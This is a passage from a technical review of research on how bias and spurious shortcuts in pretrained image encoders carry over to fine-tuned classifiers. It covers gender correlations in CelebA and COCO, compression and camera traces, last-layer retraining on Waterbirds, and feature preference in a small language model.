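More data didn't always narrow the gap between the encoders, either. In another supplementary experiment on COCO, Wang and Russakovsky split the photographs by how well the objects in them predicted a person's gender. In the half where objects and gender were closely linked, the gap between the gender encoder and the control grew when the target set increased from 1,000 to 10,000 photographs. They suggest that the link was so strong that the network benefited from continuing to learn it. So the sample sizes for earrings and eye bags are poor guides to how much data another task would need.

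### Correcting the bias through the target data

Since correlation level affects inheritance, a builder may reduce bias by changing the mix of photographs used for fine-tuning. Wang and Russakovsky tested this with encoders that people download. Two of them, MoCo and SimCLR, learn without labels by matching altered versions of the same picture. Two others had learned from labelled images, one from objects (ImageNet) and one from scenes (Places). They also trained a network from scratch. For each task, they fixed the correlation level of the test set at 20% or 80% and varied that of the fine-tuning set from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

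This should work because a network that relies on gender makes more mistakes in training, which pushes it towards the eyes themselves. For example, a training set might contain photographs of 500 men and 500 women, half of whom have bags under their eyes. At a correlation level of 20%, 400 men and 100 women have them, so guessing from gender alone is right 80% of the time. At 40%, 300 men and 200 women have them, and the same guess is right only 60% of the time.

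The next table shows their results for a fine-tuned MoCo encoder on this attribute, with a test set that stayed at 20%. AUC measures accuracy as the probability that the network scores a random face with eye bags above a random face without them. A negative difference means more false positives among men.

| Correlation level in training | Right by guessing from gender (example above) | AUC, new photographs | Difference, new photographs | AUC, reweighted | Difference, reweighted |
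|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

In the columns for new photographs, the builder collects different pictures and keeps the total at 1,024. In the reweighted columns, the builder keeps the original pictures and gives the underrepresented combinations more weight in the loss. Moving from 20% to 30% with new photographs cut the difference by about 40% and left the AUC unchanged. Reweighting helped less, as might be expected given that weights stop mattering once a classifier fits every training example. With only 128 photographs, the mix had to change more.

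The COCO results show the same pattern less consistently, because people in COCO appear in more varied scenes and their gender is harder to see. For recognising chairs, with 5,000 photographs and a correlation level of 20%, MoCo had an AUC of 0.81 and a difference of −0.015. The Places encoder was more accurate, at 0.84, but also more biased, at −0.024. Fine-tuning the Places encoder at a correlation level of 40% kept its AUC at 0.84 and reduced the difference to −0.002. The differences on chairs were small to begin with, at most 2.4 percentage points. Wang and Russakovsky, whose comparison also included SimCLR, conclude that for each task some mix of target photographs reduces a more biased encoder's bias while preserving its accuracy.

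These experiments show that a builder can reduce a network's total bias, but not that inheritance disappears. Wang and Russakovsky did not repeat the correction with the gender encoder and its controls, so they didn't measure whether the gap between those encoders closes. Changing the target data could leave the encoder's contribution in place and offset it with a weaker contribution from the data. This may not matter to someone who only cares about the finished network, unless the network is later used on data where the offset no longer holds.

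*AI Supply Chains* (2025) reports a similar pattern for deliberate attempts to make a pretrained model fairer. Some ways of fine-tuning could undo the fairness imposed during pretraining, whatever its type or strength. But when several criteria were considered together, the pretraining choice still imposed additional trade-offs on the finished models. Adjusting one measure of bias through fine-tuning therefore doesn't necessarily erase the effects of pretraining.

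### Appearances missing from pretraining

Wang and Russakovsky also studied underrepresentation, in which an encoder has seen only some forms of an object. For example, an encoder that has seen soap only in pump bottles may do worse on bars of soap. They simulated this with 12 pairs of facial attributes, such as blond and brown hair as two forms of "light hair". They took one encoder that had learned to recognise the first form and another that had learned the second, and fine-tuned both on 128 photographs with equal numbers of the two forms. On the second form, the encoder that had never learned it scored 0.124 lower in AUC than the other encoder. With 1,024 photographs, the gap fell to 0.036.

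Raising the second form's share of the positive fine-tuning examples from 10% to 30% often compensated for the gap in pretraining. At 30%, the encoder that had missed this form in pretraining matched the other encoder at 10% on six of the 12 pairs with 128 photographs and on eight with 1,024.

They found a larger effect with Dollar Street, a geographically diverse set of household object photographs. The target set had 128 photographs, 90% from COCO, which mostly shows richer regions, and 10% from Dollar Street. An encoder pretrained on GeoDE, which is also geographically diverse, reached 13.1% accuracy on Dollar Street, against 8.4% for an ImageNet encoder. Doubling the share of Dollar Street photographs to 20% raised the ImageNet encoder's accuracy to 21.7%. The GeoDE encoder would presumably have gained from the extra photographs too, so the comparison shows the value of suitable target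 data but doesn't show that the choice of encoder stopped mattering.

### Why the two papers disagree

Salman and colleagues conclude that balancing the target data does not necessarily remove an inherited shortcut, but Wang and Russakovsky conclude that fairly small changes to the target data can correct one. Wang and Russakovsky attribute the difference to frozen layers, since they trained every layer. They describe their results as an upper bound on what fine-tuning can achieve.

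This explanation works for the yellow square but not for the natural associations. Salman and colleagues found that reliance on these associations persisted under full fine-tuning on COCO and CelebA. Freezing layers doesn't guarantee that reliance will persist, either. Wang and Russakovsky themselves cite work by Kirichenko and colleagues in which retraining only the last layer on all of CelebA's training data helped a network overcome a spurious correlation.

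The experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Cats and dogs (COCO) | Age (CelebA) | Attributes (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What pretraining taught | People go with dogs | Men tend to be old, women young | How to tell men from women |
| Target photographs | 970 | 10,000 | 1,024 in the main tests |
| Shortcut in the target data | Absent | No men, or men spread evenly across ages | Both genders present, usually correlated with the label |
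| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| Fine-tuning settings | Fixed | Fixed | Chosen by search on validation data |
| Measure | Accuracy with and without people | Accuracy on men and women | False positives on women and men |

Gaps in the target sets explain two of the results. The COCO target set had no people and one of the CelebA sets had no men, so training had no examples that could correct the shortcut. Wang and Russakovsky's target sets always contained both genders.

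The result for the balanced CelebA sets is harder to explain. A shortage of target data cannot be the reason, because the sets included men and women of both age groups and had 10,000 photographs, more than the 4,096 at which the encoders converged on eye bags.

A more likely explanation is what the encoder learned in pretraining. In the age experiment, the encoder had learned to use gender as evidence of age, and the target task was also to judge age, so a signal that merged the two could have carried the shortcut over. The gender encoder had learned no such connection, so its effect depended on whether gender helped predict the labels in the target data. Wang and Russakovsky also excluded age from their 11 attributes because it looks different on men and women, which left out the kind of task where the label would be hardest to separate from gender.

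The network and its training could also contribute. Wang and Russakovsky used only ResNet-50 and expected their results to carry over to other architectures, partly because of the yellow-square tests. In those tests, however, ResNet-18 kept the most reliance on the square under full fine-tuning. They also searched for the learning rate and weight decay with the lowest validation loss, which may have let fine-tuning change the encoder more thoroughly than about 200 updates at fixed settings.

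Finally, the papers apply different standards. Salman and colleagues count any sensitivity beyond the control encoder's as persistence. In their correction experiments, Wang and Russakovsky look for a target mix that lowers bias without a large loss of accuracy. A network could meet both standards, because a small inherited effect can remain detectable after the builder has corrected most of the bias.

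### Later work

No one appears to have directly replicated either paper's experiments. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes research on bias transfer as concentrated on language and names Salman and colleagues as the only exception in computer vision, but it overlooks Wang and Russakovsky.

The closest follow-up, *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025), uses ten existing CLIP encoders instead of planting an association. The encoders have similar general accuracy but different levels of social bias. The study connected each one to the same language model and trained the connecting layers to caption images and answer questions about them. It then compared the encoders' original bias with the bias of the finished systems, using several measures and covering gender, skin tone and ethnicity.

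None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). But with only ten encoders, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to pass the usual threshold, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. An encoder's bias also depended on the pictures used to measure it. The encoder with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on photographs of guitars. A single score for an encoder may therefore not predict bias on a task with different pictures.

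Ramos and colleagues propose that training to fit the same language model makes the systems alike, whichever encoder they start from. The average similarity between the systems' representations rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after. They take this as support for the convergence that Wang and Russakovsky found, but they didn't vary the amount of training data. Two representations can also be very similar overall while differing in how strongly they respond to gender. The CLIP encoders stayed frozen during training, so if freezing were enough to pass on an encoder's bias, the more biased encoders should have produced the more biased systems.

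## Experiments that vary compression and camera traces during pretraining

Encoders respond to features people can see, such as a yellow square or whether a face looks like a man's, but also to pixel patterns that people don't notice. Cameras and the software that stores or resizes photographs leave such patterns. These patterns don't determine what a picture shows, but they can correlate with it, so an encoder can learn them as shortcuts.

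### How the traces arise

JPEG, the usual format for photographs, saves space by discarding detail that people barely see. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the fine detail in each block, more coarsely at lower quality settings. It can also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness (chroma subsampling). The same photograph saved at quality 75 and at quality 95 may look identical, but the rounding leaves different patterns in the pixels.

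Cameras leave traces as well. Most sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. A high ISO setting, which makes the camera more sensitive to light, adds noise, and the aperture setting affects how much of the scene is sharp.

Photographers choose camera settings to suit the subject, so the traces these settings leave correlate with content. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found such correlations in Re-LAION-2B, a huge dataset of captioned web images. Pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time. Compression can also correlate with content, because pictures of one kind often go through similar processing.

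*Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) describes some detection datasets in which all the real images are JPEGs and all the generated ones are in a lossless format. In *Fake or JPEG?* (2024), Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues showed that detectors trained on one widely used dataset learn from compression and image size. These shortcuts come from the task data, but an encoder might also have become sensitive to the same features during pretraining.

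### Traces in released encoders

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for these traces in 47 released encoders. Some had learned from labelled images, some from images alone, and some, such as CLIP, from images paired with captions. The researchers saved each ImageNet photograph with one of six JPEG settings, chosen at random, then trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from each encoder's frozen representation. With some of the caption-trained encoders, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

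Camera traces are harder to test, because a classifier could guess the camera settings from a photograph's subject. Ramos and colleagues therefore collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with camera data and masked the central 95% of each image, which left too little for the encoders to recognise objects. A linear classifier then predicted which of nine manufacturers had made the camera, a task where random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. Its accuracy exceeded 20% with every caption-trained encoder and 30% with some. Accuracy was higher on unmasked photographs, which suggests that camera traces and content correlate in this collection too.

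These results show that the traces can be read from the representations. To find out whether they also affect predictions about content, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture according to the training pictures with the most similar representations. For each test photograph, they gave training pictures of the same class the same compression as the photograph, and gave all other training pictures a different one. Then they reversed the arrangement. They illustrate the effect with one photograph and one of the most affected encoders. Four of the photograph's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the right class when every picture had the same compression, compared with eight in the first arrangement and two in the reversed one.

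Across the encoders, JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. But accuracy typically dropped only slightly when all the training images had one compression setting and the test image had another, or when compression varied at random. The large errors therefore came from compression that correlated with class. A standard robustness test would miss them because it alters every test image in the same way.

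To test the effect of camera traces, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner in a collection. All the encoders did worse when the other pictures in the collection came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. One encoder that was otherwise nearly perfect fell below 85%. Content can't explain the difference, because both photographs in a pair show the same thing.

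Ramos and colleagues could not establish why the encoders respond to these traces. Retraining such models is expensive, and developers often keep the training data private.

### Measuring sensitivity

Stojnić and colleagues proposed that encoders learn the traces as shortcuts because they correlate with labels or captions during pretraining. They tested this with three measures based on the earlier study:

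- **Metadata prediction** is the accuracy of a linear classifier that identifies a trace, such as the compression setting, from the frozen representation.
- **Semantic prediction** is the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier that identifies the content of ordinary ImageNet photographs.
- **Semantic prediction distraction** is the change in performance when the traces favour wrong answers instead of right ones.

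For compression and other processing, distraction is

Δ_p = |A_pos-same − A_neg-same|

where A_pos-same is accuracy when pictures of the right class share the test picture's processing, and A_neg-same is accuracy when pictures of the wrong classes share it. If these accuracies are 80% and 74%, distraction is 6 points. For cameras, it is the difference in how often the encoder finds the matching photograph in the two kinds of collection.

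Metadata prediction shows only that a trace can be read from the encoder's features. The distraction test comes closer to showing that a model relies on the trace, because the experimenters change the traces while keeping the content the same. However, they alter the training pictures as well as the test picture.

For a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, the linear classifier identified the compression setting 37.3% of the time, and semantic prediction accuracy was 78.2%. Distraction was 2.7 points for compression, 4.2 for resizing and 3.5 for camera type. These effects are modest, given that the test makes the traces as misleading as possible.

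### Correlations already present in ImageNet

To measure how strongly compression goes with content, Stojnić and colleagues used Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1)))

Here χ² measures how far the observed counts depart from those expected if compression and class were unrelated, n is the number of images, and k is the smaller of the number of compression settings and the number of classes. V ranges from 0, when compression and class are unrelated, to 1, when their association is as strong as possible. V was 0.047 for ImageNet-1k, the usual version with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 21,000.

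Chance probably accounts for part of both values. In a finite dataset, V is usually above zero even if compression and class are unrelated. With these numbers of images and classes, the standard formula puts the values expected by chance at roughly 0.03 and 0.04. ImageNet-21k still has the stronger correlation after allowing for this.

The researchers then compared released encoders of four architectures, each pretrained on one of the two datasets. Those pretrained on ImageNet-21k consistently encoded more information about the traces and were more easily distracted by them. This fits the hypothesis, but ImageNet-21k also has far more images and classes, and the training recipes differed slightly.

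### Planting a correlation with compression

To isolate the correlation between compression and class, Stojnić and colleagues introduced it into ImageNet-1k. They combined 11 JPEG quality levels, from 75 to 95, with two chroma subsampling modes to make 22 compression labels, and randomly assigned one label to each class. They then recompressed every image, using its class's label with probability p and a random label otherwise. Compression is unrelated to class at p = 0 and depends entirely on class at p = 100%. Cramér's V between the two is roughly equal to p.

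Each label goes with about 45 of the 1,000 classes, so compression narrows down the class without identifying it, much as the yellow square indicated a dog but not the breed.

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each version of the dataset. As the planted correlation became stronger, the linear classifier identified compression more accurately and distraction increased. The yellow-square experiment, which varied only how often the square appeared, showed no clear relation like this.

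Semantic prediction accuracy on ordinary test photographs hardly changed when the correlation was weak, but fell when it was strong. On test photographs recompressed by the same rule as the training set, accuracy rose with the correlation. A developer whose test images came from the same source as the training images would therefore see an improvement, even though the encoder had become worse at recognising ordinary photographs.

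At p = 0, the linear classifier did little better than guessing, and worse than it did with an encoder trained on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the original dataset contains a natural correlation. But random recompression also exposes the encoder to more varied compression within each class, which could reduce sensitivity by itself. This doesn't affect comparisons between values of p, because the researchers recompressed every image in those datasets.

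The same pattern appeared with two vision transformers, and when the researchers introduced a correlation with image size instead of compression. In another variant, they fixed the compression of every image in some classes and randomised it in the rest. This had a stronger effect than fixing it for the same proportion of images within every class, perhaps just because it creates a stronger correlation. Fixing compression in half the classes gives a V of about 0.71, while fixing it for half the images in every class gives 0.5.

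### Effects on other traces and deeper layers

The planted correlation involved only compression, but it made other traces easier to predict from the encoder's features, including resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture. Stojnić and colleagues infer that the encoder learned to represent fine pixel patterns in general. This is plausible because compression, resizing and camera processing all alter fine detail, so features that distinguish one trace may also respond to others. An encoder could therefore be sensitive to a trace that predicted nothing in its pretraining data.

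The strength of the correlation also affected how far the traces persisted through the network. A ResNet-50 processes an image in five successive blocks, and Stojnić and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of each. In every encoder they tested, compression was easy to read after two blocks and easier still after three. It then became harder to read in the deeper blocks of the encoder trained on ordinary ImageNet, but kept getting easier in an encoder trained with a strong planted correlation. Resizing, which the researchers had not linked to class, also remained readable.

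Linear probes usually take the last block's output as input, so they can inherit an early layer's response to compression only if later layers preserve it.

### Camera traces in captioned images

Stojnić and colleagues also varied a correlation that arises naturally. About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B include camera data. The images have captions instead of class labels, so the researchers grouped the captions into 6,238 topics. They treated each combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and ISO as one camera label, and selected three subsets of 6.4 million images:

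| Subset | Selection | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | For each camera label, images from its 40 most frequent topics | 0.396 |
| Baseline | Images chosen at random | 0.255 |
| Weaker | For each camera label, every topic cut to the size of the least frequent one | 0.166 |

The researchers selected existing photographs without altering them, so the traces are as subtle as those in ordinary pretraining data. Selection can also change other properties of the data, but topics common in the baseline were generally common in the other subsets.

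The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each subset using CLIP's method. The stronger subset consistently produced more distraction than the baseline, and the weaker one tended to produce less. Semantic prediction was best with the weaker subset and worst with the stronger one. Two other architectures gave consistent results.

Metadata prediction, however, did not follow such a clear pattern. Stojnić and colleagues treat distraction as the more important measure. The two measures may have diverged because they respond differently to the size of the trace's contribution to the representation. Suppose content contributes +1 or −1, and a camera trace contributes +0.1 or −0.1 along a separate direction. Without noise, a linear classifier can predict the trace perfectly. Two photographs that differ only in the trace are 0.2 apart, while two that differ only in content are 2 apart, so nearest neighbours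 share content. If the trace's contribution grows to ±1.5, photographs that differ only in the trace are 3 apart and nearest neighbours share the trace instead, but the linear classifier's accuracy stays the same.

The study doesn't test this explanation. If it is right, metadata prediction could miss a change that affects linear probes, because the max-margin rule favours features with a larger scale.

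### Is correlation the only cause?

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on images that the image generator Stable Diffusion produced for the ImageNet classes, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. Compression therefore could not indicate the class, but a linear classifier still identified compression settings 29.9% of the time, and distraction from compression was 2.0 points. Distraction from resizing was 6.1 points, higher than the 4.2 for the ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet.

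Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator reproduces traces from its own training photographs, including the traces' correlations with content. Alternatively, if all pretraining images are compressed the same way, training may not suppress the encoder's response to compression, just as training a classifier only on photographs of birds on land doesn't teach it to ignore water. The encoder could then be sensitive to compression even if compression and content were uncorrelated in its pretraining data.

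Colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion disturb fine pixel patterns. Adding them during ImageNet training reduced the distraction caused by compression from 2.7 to 1.4 points, and that caused by camera type from 3.5 to 1.6. A linear layer trained afterwards to hide only the compression labels reduced the original 2.7 and 3.5 points to 0.8 and 2.3. The drop for camera type supports the idea that different traces share features in the representation.

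### From nearest neighbours to task classifiers

The experiments show that correlations in pretraining affect how sensitive an encoder is to compression and camera traces. They don't show how much of that sensitivity a classifier built on the encoder would inherit. The main tests use nearest-neighbour predictions and linear readouts of the traces on frozen features. In the compression experiments, the content test uses the same ImageNet classes as pretraining, so it doesn't involve a new task. Stojnić and colleagues leave open how strongly the sensitivity contaminates downstream tasks and the benchmarks used to compare encoders.

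A nearest-neighbour classifier uses the encoder's distances unchanged, so it can't learn to ignore a trace, whereas a linear probe or a fully fine-tuned model can with suitable target data. Neither study measures how much a model relies on these traces after fine-tuning on a new task.

Stojnić and colleagues tested one new task, detecting AI-generated images, again with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Encoders pretrained with strong compression correlations did noticeably better than one trained on ordinary ImageNet. Sensitivity to fine pixel patterns helps here because these patterns differ between generated and real images. But some detection datasets also store real and generated images in different formats, so better performance on such a benchmark could partly reflect the compression shortcut that Grommelt and colleagues identified.

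## Linear probes and full fine-tuning compared on the same tasks

Given a pretrained encoder and a set of target photographs, a practitioner can fit a linear probe, fine-tune the whole network, or fine-tune it and then fit a new last layer. On Waterbirds, freezing or training the encoder matters less than whether the last layer is trained on enough birds on the wrong background, such as waterbirds on land.

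Two studies together cover the main combinations for the same kind of encoder, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, kept the encoder frozen, while Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned it. These are the worst-group accuracies:

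| Encoder | Last layer fitted to the biased training set | Last layer fitted to balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 60.2% | 82.9% |
| Fully fine-tuned | 68.8% | 91.1% |

Balanced data added about 22 points in both rows. Fine-tuning added about 8 points in both columns, but that figure is much less certain because it comes from comparing studies with different procedures. In other studies, fine-tuned ImageNet networks have scored from 60.0% to 73.8% on similar data, so fine-tuning on the biased set may do no better than a probe. Ye and colleagues used one procedure throughout and found a 1.8-point gain, which also suggests that fine-tuning adds little, although their measure was more lenient.

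### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced the method behind the 91.1% figure in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They first fine-tune the whole network on the biased training set as usual, then discard the last layer. Next, they fit a logistic regression to the encoder's representations of a small held-out set of photographs, which has equal numbers of every combination of bird and background. Because the result depends on which photographs are in the balanced set, they repeat the fit on ten different random subsets and average the weights.

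In a balanced set the background doesn't predict the bird, so using it does little to help the new last layer fit the data. Retraining the last layer leaves the encoder unchanged, so the rise from 68.8% to 91.1% means that the fine-tuned encoder already represented the birds well and that the original last layer gave too much weight to the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested this without retraining anything. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then showed each network the test birds on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

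| Training photographs | Ordinary test photographs | Test birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of birds on their usual background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on their usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on their usual background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| All birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background, and it misclassified most of the worst group. When the background was removed, it classified birds almost as well as a network trained only on birds without backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a photograph is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This explains how a strong background score can outweigh the bird score even when the network can classify the bird correctly on its own.

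The network in the last row saw no backgrounds during fine-tuning, so the target data could not have taught it to associate water with waterbirds. Backgrounds still cut its worst-group accuracy by about 20 points, which may reflect a shortcut inherited from the pretrained encoder. The network in the first row, which saw both backgrounds equally often with each kind of bird, lost only 2.8 points. This matches the theoretical difference between a shortcut that is absent from the target data and one that varies independently of the label. However, the larger drop could also arise because a cluttered picture is harder to classify than a bird on grey. Repeating the experiment with a differently pretrained encoder would show how much of the drop is inherited.

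### Whether the core features come from pretraining

ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, so the encoder may already have learned good features for birds before fine-tuning on Waterbirds. In that case, last-layer retraining would show only that fine-tuning preserved those features.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on artificial images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed one of a pair that is harder to tell apart, such as a coat or a dress. The bottom half determined the label, and the top half agreed with it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. When the halves always agreed, the network relied entirely on the top half and scored 0% on the worst group. A logistic regression fitted to the network's features on balanced data could still tell the harder pair apart accurately when the bottom half showed digits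 or clothes. When it showed cars and trucks, the regression was accurate only if the halves disagreed in some of the network's training images.

A network can therefore learn core features from biased data without pretraining, unless the core feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut and the two always agree. The separate test on grey backgrounds is weaker evidence of this for these images, because a blank top half isn't neutral. It resembles a 1, which has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may still base its answer on the top half.

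In addition to Waterbirds and CelebA, Izmailov and colleagues ran the tests on satellite photographs, chest X-rays and two text datasets. The satellite photographs and X-rays look very different from ImageNet images, so the networks had to learn many of the relevant features from the target data. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with methods designed to protect the group where the model performs worst. One of these methods, group DRO, minimises the loss on that group instead of the average loss, so it needs a group label for every training example.

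On Waterbirds, group DRO scored 90.6% and ordinary fine-tuning 68.8%. But after last-layer retraining, the ordinary network scored 91.1% and the group DRO network 90.0%. Across all the datasets, no protective method beat ordinary fine-tuning by more than one or two points after this retraining. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that these methods mainly improve how the last layer weights the features. The features themselves depend much more on the encoder's architecture and pretraining. A newer pretrained network, ConvNeXt, reached 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA after ordinary fine-tuning and last-layer retraining. It reached only 50% on the satellite photographs, though that was a record at the time.

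### Where last-layer retraining falls short

A last layer can only reweight the features it receives, so it can't separate a disease from a hospital's equipment if one feature responds to both. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data and found that retrained classifiers could still be susceptible to spurious correlations. Retraining can raise worst-group accuracy a good deal and still leave some reliance on these correlations.

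The encoder may also lose useful information before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) fitted the new classifier to features selected from every layer of the network, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. A builder who uses only the final representation may therefore underestimate how much the network has learned about the core feature. But earlier layers can also contain more traces of compression and other fine detail, so the builder has to select features rather than add them all.

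Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining on balanced data worked significantly better with held-out photographs than with reused training photographs. This is probably because the encoder has already memorised details of the exceptions in the training set, which makes them easy to classify from details that do not carry over to new birds. The standard version of the method also requires a background label for every photograph in the balanced set.

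### Separating birds from backgrounds in a frozen encoder

Darbinyan and colleagues asked whether someone who knows the shortcut could remove it from a frozen encoder's representation. They used a ResNet-50, which represents each photograph as 2,048 numbers. With masks marking which pixels belonged to the bird, they estimated how strongly each number depended on the bird and on the background.

Keeping only the 100 numbers most specific to the bird raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. So some numbers mainly represent either birds or backgrounds, but many mix the two. In DINOv2, a newer encoder trained without labels, the researchers found no such separation, and dropping individual numbers made the classifier worse.

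A linear transformation separated the features more successfully. Darbinyan and colleagues trained one to split the representation into three parts: one that predicts the bird, one that predicts the background, and one that holds everything else needed to reconstruct the original numbers. They repeated examples from the small groups so that all four groups counted equally, and penalised any statistical dependence between the bird part and the background part. These were the results for the ResNet-50:

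| Features given to the linear classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full representation | 83.1% | 60.2% |
| 20 directions of highest variance in the full representation | 81.7% | 51.3% |
| 100 numbers most focused on the bird | 88.0% | 67.7% |
| Bird part after the transformation | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| 20 directions of highest variance in the bird part | 93.9% | 81.7% |
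| Full representation, classifier fitted to balanced data | 92.3% | 82.9% |

The transformation needed background labels but no extra photographs. Its result was within about one point of that of the classifier fitted to balanced data, which Darbinyan and colleagues treat as an upper bound. That bound is an estimate with a standard deviation of 3.9 points between runs. A classifier with only 20 features also has less capacity to memorise the exceptions, so better separation may not be the only cause of the improvement.

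The second row fits the earlier account of why probes favour shortcuts. A classifier restricted to the directions of highest variance did nearly nine points worse on the worst group than one with access to the full representation. It should have done well on that group if those directions mostly represented birds, so in this encoder they seem to carry a good deal of background information.

The fitting procedure also affects the probe's score of 60.2%. Darbinyan and colleagues fitted the probe with L-BFGS, an optimiser that converges quickly, and put no penalty on the weights. They note that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a few examples at a time, can find quite different classifiers, some with higher worst-group accuracy, especially if training stops early. Comparing a probe with a fine-tuned network therefore also compares two fitting procedures, unless the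 experimenters match them.

### Target data without counterexamples

The few birds on unusual backgrounds in standard Waterbirds provide some evidence during training that background and label are different. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a version of the dataset in which every training bird appears on its usual background.

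They included CLIP, which can classify a photograph without any target data by checking whether its representation is closer to that of a phrase describing a waterbird or one describing a landbird. This is known as zero-shot classification. The results below are worst-group accuracies:

| Method | 95% of training birds on usual background | 100% on usual background |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 41.6% | 47.9% |
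| CLIP, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, fine-tuned, last layer retrained | 89.7% | 48.2% |
| Network trained and tested on the bird region only | 85.6% | 83.0% |

Fine-tuning improved CLIP by 28.6 points when the target data contained counterexamples and by 0.9 points when it did not. These gains are safer to compare than the two fine-tuned scores, because the test photographs seem to differ between the two versions of the data. Zero-shot CLIP used neither training set but still scored differently on the two versions.

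Last-layer retraining shows the same dependence, with a gain of 24.8 points in the first column and 1.8 in the second. Presumably the retraining data for the second column also lacked counterexamples, and without them a new last layer cannot learn which of two perfectly correlated features the builder wants. The encoder is less likely to be the problem, because the network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained without counterexamples still recognised birds on grey backgrounds.

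The low zero-shot scores show that CLIP does badly on the worst group before any training on Waterbirds, but the background may not be the only reason. "Waterbird" and "landbird" are unusual words, and CLIP may match some species to the wrong word whatever the background. The fine-tuned score in the second column doesn't show whether the network inherited its reliance on the background from CLIP, learned it from the target photographs, or both, since any of these would produce a score in this range. The ImageNet network's similar score of 46.4% suggests that a fully biased target set is enough to produce poor results with quite different encoders.

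Liu and colleagues reached 79.7% without counterexamples in the training set by giving the network outside information, namely that the task concerned birds. They used the image regions that CLIP associates with the phrase "a bird" to separate the bird's features from the rest. The score is close to the 83.0% reached by the network that saw only the bird region. However, they stopped training when worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest, which requires some counterexamples to measure. They did the same for the competing methods, so the ranking is fair, but a developer with no counterexamples could not follow this procedure.

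They also point out that several methods beat the bird-only network when the training data included counterexamples, which may mean that researchers have tuned their methods too closely to Waterbirds. Their bird-only network may also not have been especially good. Kirichenko and colleagues' equivalent network scored 95.5%, higher than any method in this comparison.

### Which feature a text classifier learns

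Experiments on language models have examined which of two features a classifier learns when its training data contains no counterexamples to separate them. For example, researchers trained classifiers to distinguish code with Spanish text from English prose, then tested them on English code and Spanish prose to see whether they had learned to recognise code or language. From 37 features, including formality, emotional tone and lying, the researchers could build 663 pairs. They also reversed the pairing in each one, for a total of 1,326 tests.

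The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. For each contest between two features, the experimenters fully fine-tuned the model to classify passages, and separately trained a linear probe on its internal activations, averaged over each passage. For both methods, they could assign each feature a single strength and predict the winner of a contest by comparing the two strengths. On pairs not used to calculate the strengths, these predictions were correct 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probing.

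A feature's strength for the probe closely follows how far it moves the average activation. A simplified calculation explains why. Suppose that, measured from the centre of the data, code moves the representation by a vector a and prose by −a, while Spanish moves it by b and English by −b. Spanish code then lies at a + b and English prose at −(a + b). A heavily regularised probe points roughly from one class average to the other, so its weights are proportional to a + b. English code lies at a − b, and its score is proportional to

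(a + b)·(a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

If a has length 2 and b has length 3, the score is 4 − 9 = −5. The probe groups English code with English prose because language moves the representation further than code does. As before, the probe favors the larger-scale feature, in this case when the two features always agree in training.

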